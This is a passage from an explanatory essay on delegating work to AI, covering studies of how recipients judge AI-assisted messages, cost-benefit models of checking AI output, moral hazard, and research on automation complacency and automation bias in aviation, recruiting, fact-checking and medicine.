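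In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine that a good friend called Taylor had replied to a message from them, for example about feeling burnt out. Those who read that an AI had helped Taylor revise the reply thought Taylor had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the friendship, than those who read that Taylor had revised it alone. Help from another person had a similar effect, which suggests that people mind the outsourcing itself and not only the use of AI.

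Recipients can also value a message less once they know an AI wrote it, even if it does its job well. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply. Replies written by an AI made them feel more heard than replies written by other people. But they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, so more than the words seemed to matter to them.

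These results don't settle whether people value a sender's effort for itself or only as evidence that the sender cares. Recipients who learn that an AI wrote a message lose both the effort and the evidence. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to first convince every recipient that the sender cared, then vary who wrote the message. Taylor was also imaginary, and people may be more forgiving of a longtime friend.

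Such a message can go badly wrong, as one did at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College in February 2023. After a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the college's office for equity, diversity and inclusion emailed its students about looking after one another and building an inclusive community. A note at the end credited ChatGPT. Students complained to the campus newspaper, and one said there was a twisted irony in having a computer write about togetherness. The office apologised for its poor judgment, and two of its deans stepped back from their duties there while the college looked into it.

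The email gave students little information they needed. It was mainly meant to let them know that people at the college were thinking about them, and the note at the end gave them reason to doubt that. The staff may still have been upset by the killings and afraid of choosing the wrong words. But if they left the thinking to ChatGPT as well as the wording, the email failed in its purpose regardless of how they felt.

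### What people choose to keep

People who value doing a task themselves should want to keep it even when a machine could do it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated nine everyday tasks from a list of 45 by how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 31.8 percent of the answers were "none". That lowest-rated group included journaling, which is hard to delegate because people do it to work through their own feelings.

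People who worried more that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted only slightly less of it. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.08 points less automation, while each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with wanting 0.47 points more. Respondents also trusted AI least with emotional support, so they may have wanted to keep those tasks because they expected a machine to do them badly. After accounting for the other factors, Wheeler and colleagues detected no link between how much automation respondents wanted for a task and how much the task affected the well-being of people they cared about. This result fits poorly with the idea that people keep for themselves whatever they care about.

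The high score for communication is weak evidence against Griffith, because the five tasks in that group were drafting everyday messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. None of them involved writing to a widow. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people want to keep the final say, though only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. All the answers were also about imagined AI systems.

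In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three with help from real AI assistants. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, for a bonus that depended on their gains. Everyone played three games, each with a different assistant. The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate moved for the player, who couldn't veto the move. They could also play any turn without the AI. When asked afterwards which they would want in future games, 44 percent chose the Advisor, 19 percent the Delegate, 15 percent the Coach and 21 percent none of them.

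The experiment doesn't establish that players who preferred the Advisor gave up money to stay in control, because it doesn't clearly show that the Delegate paid them more. Groups with the Delegate did earn the most, gaining 0.084 more than groups without AI, which on average had reached 0.537 of the highest possible gain. Zhu and colleagues call this increase significant in their abstract, but it isn't significant after their own correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.10). For individual players, the increase was 0.028 and even less certain. In the Delegate games, players who never let the AI make an offer for them earned slightly more on average than those who did (0.218 against 0.201), perhaps because better bargainers preferred to play for themselves.

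Players could not easily have known which mode would earn them the most, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell them that the AI bargained better than people. A player who cared only about her bonus would therefore have had good reason to check the AI's moves before making them. Players who took the Advisor's help with an offer sent its suggestion unchanged 70.6 percent of the time, so many of them were not insisting on doing the work themselves. One player liked still having "full control", but he may only have wanted to be able to stop a bad trade.

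### A test for delegating

Preferences are an uncertain guide, so it helps to ask Nozick's question about one task at a time: would the same result serve the purpose if it came about by other means? The result must be described without saying who produced it, or the answer will always be no. If the accident report simply appeared overnight, it would serve its purpose just as well. The student's essay would not, and neither would reaching the finish line of a marathon without running it.

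When delegating a task leaves something out, it matters what is left out and who would miss it. If the widow would miss only the assurance that her friend cares, he can reassure her by visiting. If she wants him to have remembered her husband, he has to do that himself, though an AI can still correct his spelling. Griffith would miss the pleasure of printing his own shirts, which is a good reason for him to keep printing them, but someone who buys a shirt instead hasn't let anyone down.

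*When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* classifies the technology rather than the tasks. "Tool AI" leaves intact the activities that are central to meaning, dignity and social recognition, while "substitutive AI" replaces people in them. This distinction could help a school or a company decide what to introduce, but it would first have to work out which activities are central. The same chatbot can also fall into either category, depending on which letter someone uses it to write.

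Griffith suggests asking why anyone should do a task at all if its outcome is menial. Asking this would help people get rid of some pointless reports, but dull work such as keeping the accident log can still matter.

People may disagree about what a task is for, and the test can't settle that. A groom might think wedding vows are for pleasing the guests, in which case an AI could write them. The bride may think they are for him to work out what he is promising her. Since he is making the promise to her, her view should count for more than his convenience. He could still ask an AI for ten suggestions, and if he crosses out nine because they aren't true of the two of them, he has done much of that thinking himself.

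## Why someone who cares may still check less

When nobody minds who does a task, the person who delegates it mainly has to decide how carefully to check the result. People may check less as an AI improves. Economists explain this by pointing out that checking takes time and is less useful when there are fewer faults to find. Checking less is therefore not necessarily a sign of caring less, although a critic could take it as one.

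Suppose the plant manager also has an AI write orders for spare parts. Let *p* be the chance that an order contains a fault, such as a wrong part number. Let *d* be the chance that she catches the fault if she checks, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. A check saves her *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose she catches 90 percent of faults, a check takes $5 worth of her time, and a wrong part costs $100 to send back and replace. Correcting a fault she has caught costs next to nothing. If 12 percent of the AI's orders are faulty, a check saves $10.80 on average, so she checks every order. She still misses faults in 1.2 percent of orders. On average, checking costs her $5 per order and missed faults cost $1.20, for a total of $6.20.

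Then a new version of the AI gets only 2 percent of orders wrong. A check now saves $1.80 on average and still costs $5, so she stops checking. The share of orders that go out wrong rises from 1.2 to 2 percent, but her average cost falls to $2 per order. A storeman who counted the wrong parts that arrived might well conclude that she had stopped caring, but she minds each one as much as before. If a wrong part would instead stop a production line and cost $1,000, a check would save $18 on average, and she should start checking again.

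| Faulty orders | Loss per fault | Average saving from a check | Average cost if she checks | Average cost if she doesn't | Better choice | Orders that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $100 | $10.80 | $6.20 | $12.00 | Check | 1.2% |
| 2% | $100 | $1.80 | $5.20 | $2.00 | Don't check | 2% |
| 2% | $1,000 | $18.00 | $7.00 | $20.00 | Check | 0.2% |

In this calculation, her care for the result is part of *L*. If she didn't care at all and nobody held her to account, *L* would be zero for her and she would never check, however bad the AI was. But a change in *p*, *d* or *c* can also make her stop checking, and none of these depends on how much she cares.

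The cost of checking also affects which tasks are worth delegating. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, points out that checking is sometimes much cheaper than doing the work, as when an AI copies fields from a form. A firm can then check everything and still save money. But when a task is mostly judgement, checking it properly can cost nearly as much as making the decision, so someone who delegates it has to check less or give up most of the saving.

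### How long to spend on a check

The manager doesn't have to choose between a full check and none, since she could look at an order for two minutes or for twenty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If it takes κ minutes on average to find a fault that is there, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/κ). Each extra minute is less likely to turn up a fault than the one before, so at some point it is no longer worth going on. With *L* now measured in minutes, and *R* for the minutes it takes to repair a fault once someone has caught it, the best time to spend is

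*t* = κ × ln(*p*/*p*†), where *p*† = κ/(*L* − *R*)

Here *p*† is the fault rate below which checking isn't worth doing. In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a fault that gets through wastes ten hours, so *p*† is about 0.85 percent. A person should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10 percent of the AI's drafts are faulty, and for about 4 minutes if 2 percent are.

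In both cases, 0.85 percent of the drafts go out with a fault. As Lijo puts it, a better AI model "makes the work faster, not cleaner" until it is good enough that nobody needs to check. Before then, people can get cleaner work by making faults easier to find, for example by having the AI attach its sources. So someone who cut her checking by two-thirds after an upgrade could be right to do so. Lijo tested the model only on AI systems reviewing other AI systems' drafts, so it is unclear how closely people follow it.

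### When someone else bears the loss

The manager in this example bears the consequences of her own mistakes, but a clerk who orders parts for her may not. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes *moral hazard* as arising when one person does the work and another benefits but can't see how much effort went into it. The worker then has a reason to put in less effort.

Suppose a wrong part causes the clerk $20 worth of trouble and costs the firm the other $80. With the older AI, which gets 12 percent of orders wrong, a check saves the clerk $2.16 and takes $5 worth of his time. If he thinks only of himself, he won't check, even though a check would save him and the firm a combined $10.80. He still wouldn't check if the loss rose to $1,000 and the firm bore all of the increase.

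However, if he cares what happens to the plant, some of the firm's loss will matter to him too. On these figures, he would check if he minded losing a dollar of the firm's money about a third as much as losing a dollar of his own. So moral hazard does involve too little care. But delegating to an AI didn't cause it, since he would have had the same reason not to check orders a colleague had written.

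AI may give employees more opportunities to skip checking their work. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) applies the idea of moral hazard to employees who use ChatGPT, and observes that firms often struggle to tell whether and how they use it. If a manager doesn't know which reports came from a chatbot, he can't tell which ones somebody should have checked.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Her gains and losses differ from those of her institution. In the paper's main illustration, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the institution, so she will tend to stop checking sooner than the institution would like.

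Workers in the model also differ in how good they are at finding faults. Someone who is bad at it gains little from checking, so she may hand over the task and not check at all. She can then be less useful to her employer than she was before she had the AI, even though she is neither lazy nor mistaken about how good it is. A colleague who is only very slightly better at finding faults may check thoroughly, and an employer who sees only their results could easily conclude, wrongly, that the colleague cares more. If the worker's gains and losses were the same as her employer's, having the AI could not make her less useful.

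### Less effort with a better AI

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) asked how an employer should respond when a better AI leads people to put in less effort. In their model, an employee and an AI both try to work out which of several projects is worth doing. The AI succeeds with probability *E* and the employee with probability *e*, which she can raise by working harder. Her preferred project is worth *b* to her.

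If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. She works up to the point where a little more effort would cost her as much as it gains:

(1 − *E*) × *b* = g′(*e*)

Here g′(*e*) is the burden of that last bit of effort, which rises the harder she works. As the AI improves, she has less reason to look for a good project herself, so the left side of the equation shrinks and her effort falls. How much she wants a good project, *b*, stays the same.

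If she has the final say, the left side becomes (1 − *E*β) × *b*, where β is the fraction of *b* she would still get from the project the AI recommends. She works harder than before if the AI's choice would suit her less than her own. This is why Athey and colleagues think an employer might let a person decide even when the AI would decide better.

In the model, having an AI can also leave the employer worse off, even if the employer and employee want the same project. With one simple cost function that Athey and colleagues use, and *b* set to 1, the employee's effort is 1 − *E*. Without an AI, she always finds a good project. With an AI that succeeds half the time, she halves her effort, and at least one of them finds a good project only 75 percent of the time.

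But the employer in this model ignores the burden of the employee's effort, because it falls only on the employee. If the employee worked for herself, she would be better off with the AI, since on these figures the effort she saves is worth more to her than the successes she loses. So two people can agree completely about what they want and still disagree about how hard one of them should work for it.

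Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may prefer a less reliable AI than the best one available. In some cases, the employer may even want an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the employee dislikes enough to do her own research. When Miller (2020) explained the model for Stanford's business school, she wrote that drivers with AI help might get lazy about checking their mirrors. "Lazy" is an odd word here, because the employee in the model dislikes effort no more than before.

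### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people work less when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

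Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time or almost always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice, and he analysed the other 32.

Recruiters working alone spent about 20 seconds on each résumé. Those with the 75 percent AI spent about 10 seconds longer. Those with the 85 percent AI spent about 1.5 seconds less than those working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. All the groups clicked open about the same number of parts of each résumé. So the better AI reduced effort only compared with the worse one, and it is equally accurate to say that the worse AI made people work harder.

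The evidence about accuracy is weaker. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3 percent of the time. The 75 percent AI raised this by about 3 percentage points and the 85 percent AI by about 2, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. The worse AI added 0.29 points to an average score of 7.08, and the better AI added 0.08 (p = 0.06 for the difference, or 0.05 after further adjustments). His main conclusion, that people with a better AI made worse decisions, rests on this second measure.

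In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) calculated that the recruiters with the 75 percent accurate AI were right 75.4 percent of the time, about as often as the AI alone. Those with the 85 percent accurate AI were right only 74.4 percent of the time, so they would have done about 10 percentage points better by always following it. He thinks the recruiters were, if anything, too attentive. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, where a low error rate matters more than keeping people alert.

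Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Recruiters read that the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the worse one performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They may have been reacting to those words rather than to the percentages. He is more confident in the results for time and effort.

The behaviour of the recruiters with the nearly perfect AI is the hardest to explain. They had read that it was right more than 99 percent of the time, and had tried it on eight practice résumés with feedback. Yet they spent about 19 seconds on each résumé and overruled the AI often enough to be right only about 85 percent of the time. They may not have believed the accuracy figure, or they may have felt that they ought to use their own judgement. Either way, their extra work made the results worse, so the amount of work people put in is a poor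 guide to how well they serve the outcome.

It is also a poor guide to how much these recruiters cared. They worked for an hour for a client they didn't know, and they stood to lose at most a small bonus if they chose the wrong people to interview, so even a large fall in effort might have been ordinary moral hazard.

### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran a much larger experiment for *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They asked members of the American public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy also gave them a better chance of winning $20.

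The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements rated 0.7 were true. In July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimates. The researchers used the results to predict the best way to divide the work between people and the AI. In September, they tested five ways of dividing it on 2,000 new participants.

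People made less effort when they could see the AI's figure. They looked things up for 63 percent of statements, compared with 69 percent when they couldn't see it, and spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48. Agarwal and colleagues estimate this *effort crowd-out*, the fall in people's own effort when a machine helps them, at 9 to 11 percent, though the fall in time is closer to 8 percent in their table.

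Participants reduced their effort most when the AI was confident. Seeing its figure cut the time they spent by 7 seconds on statements it put above 0.75, but by only 1 second on those between 0.25 and 0.75. In July, they spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it put at 0.5. Some of that gap may have arisen because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. But the checking formula predicts the general pattern, because a confident AI is less often wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the reduced effort made people's own judgements, before they took the AI's figure into account, only slightly worse.

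The participants' larger mistake was to give the AI too little weight. In July they were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had always agreed with the AI. They did better than the AI when its confidence was low, and were right on 62 percent of the statements it scored at 0.5. When it scored a statement below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had agreed with it.

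Agarwal and colleagues traced this mostly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. They estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study that Agarwal worked on found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave too little weight to the AI.

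The best policy let the AI decide alone when its figure was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and gave people the other statements along with the AI's figure. In September, this policy was right 74.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.3 percent when people saw the AI's figure and decided on every statement. Hiding the figure from people on the statements left to them made almost no difference. So people and the AI did best by dividing the statements between them, and gained hardly anything from working together on the same one.

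For the 2026 version, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. It was right 86.4 percent of the time on its own. The best policy would still leave 13.9 percent of the statements to people, but would raise accuracy to only 86.7 percent. If people saw the model's figures and judged every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. These estimates assume that people would treat the new model's figures as they treated the old one's, which nobody has tested.

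Moral hazard was weaker here than with the clerk, because the participants earned more by being right and the researchers also wanted them to be right. The participants bore only the effort alone. But 35 cents is a very small *L*, and few people care deeply whether a stranger's statement about Wikipedia is true. The experiment shows that people can reasonably spend less effort when an AI is confident, but not whether they would do the same with something they cared about.

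### What the formula leaves out

The checking formula explains why a person who cares might sensibly check less, but people who check less aren't necessarily being sensible. They may be wrong about *p*, as the fact-checkers were when they thought they knew better than a confident AI.

Trusting the AI too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little. If the manager believes that 2 percent of the orders are faulty when 12 percent are, she won't check, and each order will cost her $12 on average instead of $6.20. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the fault rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking on each draft, provided the AI is wrong often enough that she still does some checking. But the extra faults she misses lose more time than that, for a net loss of about 33 minutes. Someone who thinks the rate is ten times its true value loses only about 7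 minutes. Lijo notes that someone else often deals with the missed faults, so the person who checks too little may go on believing that she saves time.

She can care a great deal about the result and still make this mistake. It is also hard for her to discover, because when she stops checking, she stops learning how often the AI is wrong. By Lijo's calculation, she would have to check 352 drafts and find no faults to be 95 percent confident that the fault rate was below 0.85 percent. An update to the AI could then change the rate without her noticing.

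The formula includes only what a check saves on the current order, and leaves out what she would learn from it about later orders. It also leaves out any loss of skill from lack of practice, which would lower *d* and could harm her colleagues as well as her. Checking one order in twenty would cost her 25 cents per order, averaged over all orders, and she would probably notice before long if the AI got much worse. Caring about an outcome normally includes some effort to learn how it is going, so checking less is easier to defend than not checking at all.

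People might also fail to respond to *L*. According to the formula, the manager should start checking again when the loss from a wrong part rises from $100 to $1,000. Suppose she knows about the rise, would bear the loss herself and could easily spot a wrong part number, but keeps sending the orders unread. The AI's accuracy doesn't justify this, because with 2 percent of orders faulty, a check would save $18 on average and cost $5. She may be acting out of habit, she may have slipped into the lax monitoring that psychologists call automation complacency, or she may not care. Neither Dell'Acqua nor Agarwal and colleagues varied the loss from a mistake, so their experiments can't show how often people behave like this.

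## Automation complacency and automation bias

If the manager sends out orders unread, "complacent" seems the obvious word for her. In everyday speech it means being too pleased with how things are to worry about them, which is close to not caring. Aviation investigators once used the word in nearly that sense. In the 1970s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and others, had a manual for sorting the reports by cause. According to Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), one of the causes was complacency, meaning "self-satisfaction" that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

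An investigator can find out that a pilot didn't look at an instrument, and perhaps that he assumed it was fine, but can only guess whether he was pleased with himself. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on the subject and left self-satisfaction out of their working definition. Their definition of complacency has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and this visibly affects how the system performs, usually because she misses a failure or notices it late. The definition doesn't depend on her feelings or motives, so someone who is worried about a machine could still meet it.

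The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 fits all three parts. Soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The navigation unit began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and signalled the change only with a few small letters on its screen. For more than 30 hours the officers plotted positions from that unit without properly checking them against another source. The officer on watch reported passing an expected buoy that he hadn't seen, because the unit showed the ship on course. The ship was about 17 miles off course when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with some 1,500 people aboard. Nobody was hurt. The officer's false report was a serious lapse, but he was on the ship and had good reason to care where it was.

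### Watching gauges while flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives more detail on what appears to be the experiment's main part, which had 24 participants.

Each participant sat at a computer and did three flying tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, which was mostly automated. When a pointer moved out of its normal range, a red light usually came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the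 participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants the automation always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught nine. For the rest it alternated between the two every ten minutes. The researchers expected the people with unchanging automation to make up their minds about it early and stop looking. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who first meet a device in a routine setting form a fixed view of it.

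People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82 percent of its failures, while people whose automation had constant reliability caught 33 percent. The two groups performed similarly at first but diverged within about 20 minutes. During the last 20 minutes of the final session, the automation caught nothing. The constant-reliability group then improved but still missed more than the other group.

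Missing two-thirds of the failures is less alarming with the better automation, which left only two of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes for the person to find. If participants caught a third of those, about 1.3 malfunctions got past both them and the computer. The worse automation left seven, so at the same rate about 4.7 got past both.

Given the difference between those two figures, the checking formula implies that people with the worse automation should have watched the gauges more closely, since they had more failures to find. But the 1992 report found no significant difference between the two constant groups in the share of failures they caught. People seem to have responded to whether the automation's reliability changed and hardly at all to how reliable it was. So their misses weren't simply the result of sensibly checking a reliable machine less, though with only six people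 in each of those groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

In another experiment in the 1993 paper, people only had to watch the gauges, with no joystick or fuel to manage. They caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. How much people cared can't easily explain this, because they had no more at stake in the gauges than the other participants did.

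Participants in the three-task version also had good reasons to neglect the gauges. The researchers had told them to focus on the other two tasks because the computer would do the monitoring, although they still had to step in when it failed. If they missed a malfunction, the pointer went back to normal by itself after ten seconds and they suffered no consequences, unlike the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who ran aground.

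### Where the attention went

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. On this view, they shift their attention from the part the machine seems to be handling to the parts nobody else will do, rather than idling. The plant manager does the same if she stops reading orders so that she can watch how people use the press.

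A separate experiment in the 1992 report supports this. Participants did the same three tasks, but the computer took over one task for ten minutes at a time. When it took over the gauges or the fuel, people steered more accurately, and when it took over the steering or the fuel, they caught more of the faults on the gauges. They apparently put some of the attention they saved into the remaining tasks. The benefit shrank with practice.

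The main experiment fits this account less well. If people missed failures because they were concentrating on the joystick and the fuel, they should have done better at those tasks than people who caught more failures, but they did not. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues used this to argue that differences in how people divided their attention could not explain the result. One way to reconcile the two accounts is to suppose that people looked at the joystick task more than they needed to, without doing better at it. Eye movements can settle this where scores can't. In a 2005 study by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict that their software had also missed had looked at the radar less often than controllers who caught it.

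Other studies suggest that complacency is more likely when people have other tasks. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch a simulated air traffic display, some with a computer aid that failed twice in two hours. Those with the aid showed no sign of complacency and noticed conflicts about as well as those without it, perhaps because watching was their only job. In Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, and people who had other tasks were more likely to miss that failure than people who only watched the gauges.

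De Waard and colleagues (1999) found something similar in a driving simulator where the car steered, braked and accelerated by itself. When it failed to react to another vehicle pulling in ahead, about half of the drivers didn't take back control. Some may have been watching the road but not realized in time that the car wasn't going to brake, so their failure to act doesn't prove that they had stopped monitoring.

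How much of the task a person hands over also matters. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The more of the work a machine does, the more it helps when it is right and the worse people cope when it goes wrong. He describes an experiment in which people at the University of Michigan steered a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Some steered by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some let an autopilot follow the line for them. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked flawlessly. Then, in another trial, the line led towards a table and the hazard warning also failed. The autopilot group, which had done best on the earlier trials, did worst on this one. Those who steered along the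 line themselves had most of the benefit of the automation, and their performance suffered little when the line was wrong.

Wickens attributes the poor results to people losing track of the situation, partly because they look less at a process when a machine is running it. Across the studies he and his colleagues combined, more automation was associated with less awareness of the situation, but he acknowledges that the link was weak and doesn't establish that one caused the other.

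### Critics of the concept

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected to the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they write that to describe behaviour as complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator who watches several gauges has to look away from each of them, so she will miss a fault that comes and goes between two looks even if she checks every gauge as often as she should. Moray and Inagaki would call her complacent only if she looked less often than the best strategy requires. To establish that, a researcher has to work out the best strategy and measure how often she looks, not just count the failures she missed.

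In the gauge experiment, a fault that the automation missed lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at all the gauges every 30 seconds, and noticed any fault present, would catch a third of these faults, which is about what people with constant automation did. To catch 82 percent, they would have to glance roughly every 12 seconds. Whether 30 seconds was too long depends on how serious a missed fault is compared with a badly steered aircraft, which the experiment did not specify.

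*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It assigns costs to the ways people can divide their attention in a flight simulation of this kind and calculates which has the lowest cost. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others, as the complacency account predicts. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The result depends on the costs the model assigns, which the participants never saw, so it weakens the case for complacency in that experiment without disproving it.

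Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that passes for an explanation. If we say the officer missed the fault because he was complacent, and our only evidence that he was complacent is that he missed the fault, the explanation can never be proved wrong.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure complacency and that their predictions about it can be proved wrong. This is a good answer for the experiments, which could have contradicted the claims that people miss more failures when they have other work to do and that those who miss a conflict look at the radar less. It is a much weaker answer for accident reports, because usually nobody recorded how often the crew looked at anything, and an investigator who writes "complacency"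 may well be using the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized.

People also keep reverting to the everyday meaning of "complacency". *Misconceptions of human factors concepts* (2019) gives the example of a safety poster that urges employees to "overcome complacency". This treats complacency as a motivation problem that encouragement can fix, whereas a specialist would look at the design of the task. Critics of delegation make the same mistake if they cite research on complacency as proof that people stop caring, because in that research the word refers to how people monitor automation.

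### Following the machine

Complacency means watching a machine too little, while *automation bias* means letting its advice, or its lack of warnings, replace one's own search for evidence. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong advice despite having, or being able to find easily, information that contradicts it. If an AI lists the dangerous machines in the plant and leaves out the press, the manager makes an omission error when she concludes that the press is safe. She makes a commission error if the AI tells her to replace the guard on the wrong machine and she does so with the log open in front of her.

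The two ideas overlap. An officer who doesn't look at a second navigation system may be complacent about the first, and he also relies on its reading instead of looking for other information. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as different results of similar processes, with attention central to both. But a person can also make a commission error after looking at the contradicting evidence, because she gives too much weight to the machine.

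Experts make these errors too. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and sent them a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments showed it running normally. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing another sign of fire that had never appeared. This is evidence that they did not knowingly skip a check, since they believed they had made one.

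Expertise can reduce the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent for the inexperienced radiologists and about 46 percent for the very experienced ones.

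Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that both individuals and teams are prone to it. Practice alone doesn't prevent complacency. People can also keep using a machine after it has plainly begun to fail. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could let a computer sort characters into letters and numbers while they did another task. A third of the pilots who took part kept letting the computer do the sorting the whole time it was failing.

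In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other group's contained none. The doctors given the faulty advice scored about 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the others.

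The gap probably overstates the harm that the errors did, because doctors in the comparison group had correct advice on every case, which may have raised their scores above what they would have managed alone. Isolating the harm would have required a third group with no advice. The trial still suggests that doctors who have taken a course on using AI can be misled by its mistakes. But it used written cases, so it doesn't show whether doctors would check more carefully with a sick patient in the room.

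Changing what people can see seems to be an easier way to reduce this sort of error. Wickens reports experiments with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used a computer aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a long run of good recommendations, it gave one that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half of them had an extra display with a side view of the aircraft's altitudes. Those without it handled the first bad recommendation much worse than the good ones. The drop in performance was far smaller for those with the display, although nobody had asked them to try harder or to take the passengers' safety more seriously.

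### Missed failures and indifference

Wickens also uses a model of where people look that makes room for how much something matters to them. In simplified form, the chance that someone looks at a display is

*P*(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, effort is how hard it is to move one's eyes to it, expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that something there has changed, and value is how important the display is to the task. In this model, people rarely look at a display that seldom changes and sits off to one side, even if they value it highly. An AI that is usually right produces that kind of display. The manager's care for her workers affects only value, which is one of the four terms, and months of faultless reports will have lowered her expectancy to almost nothing.

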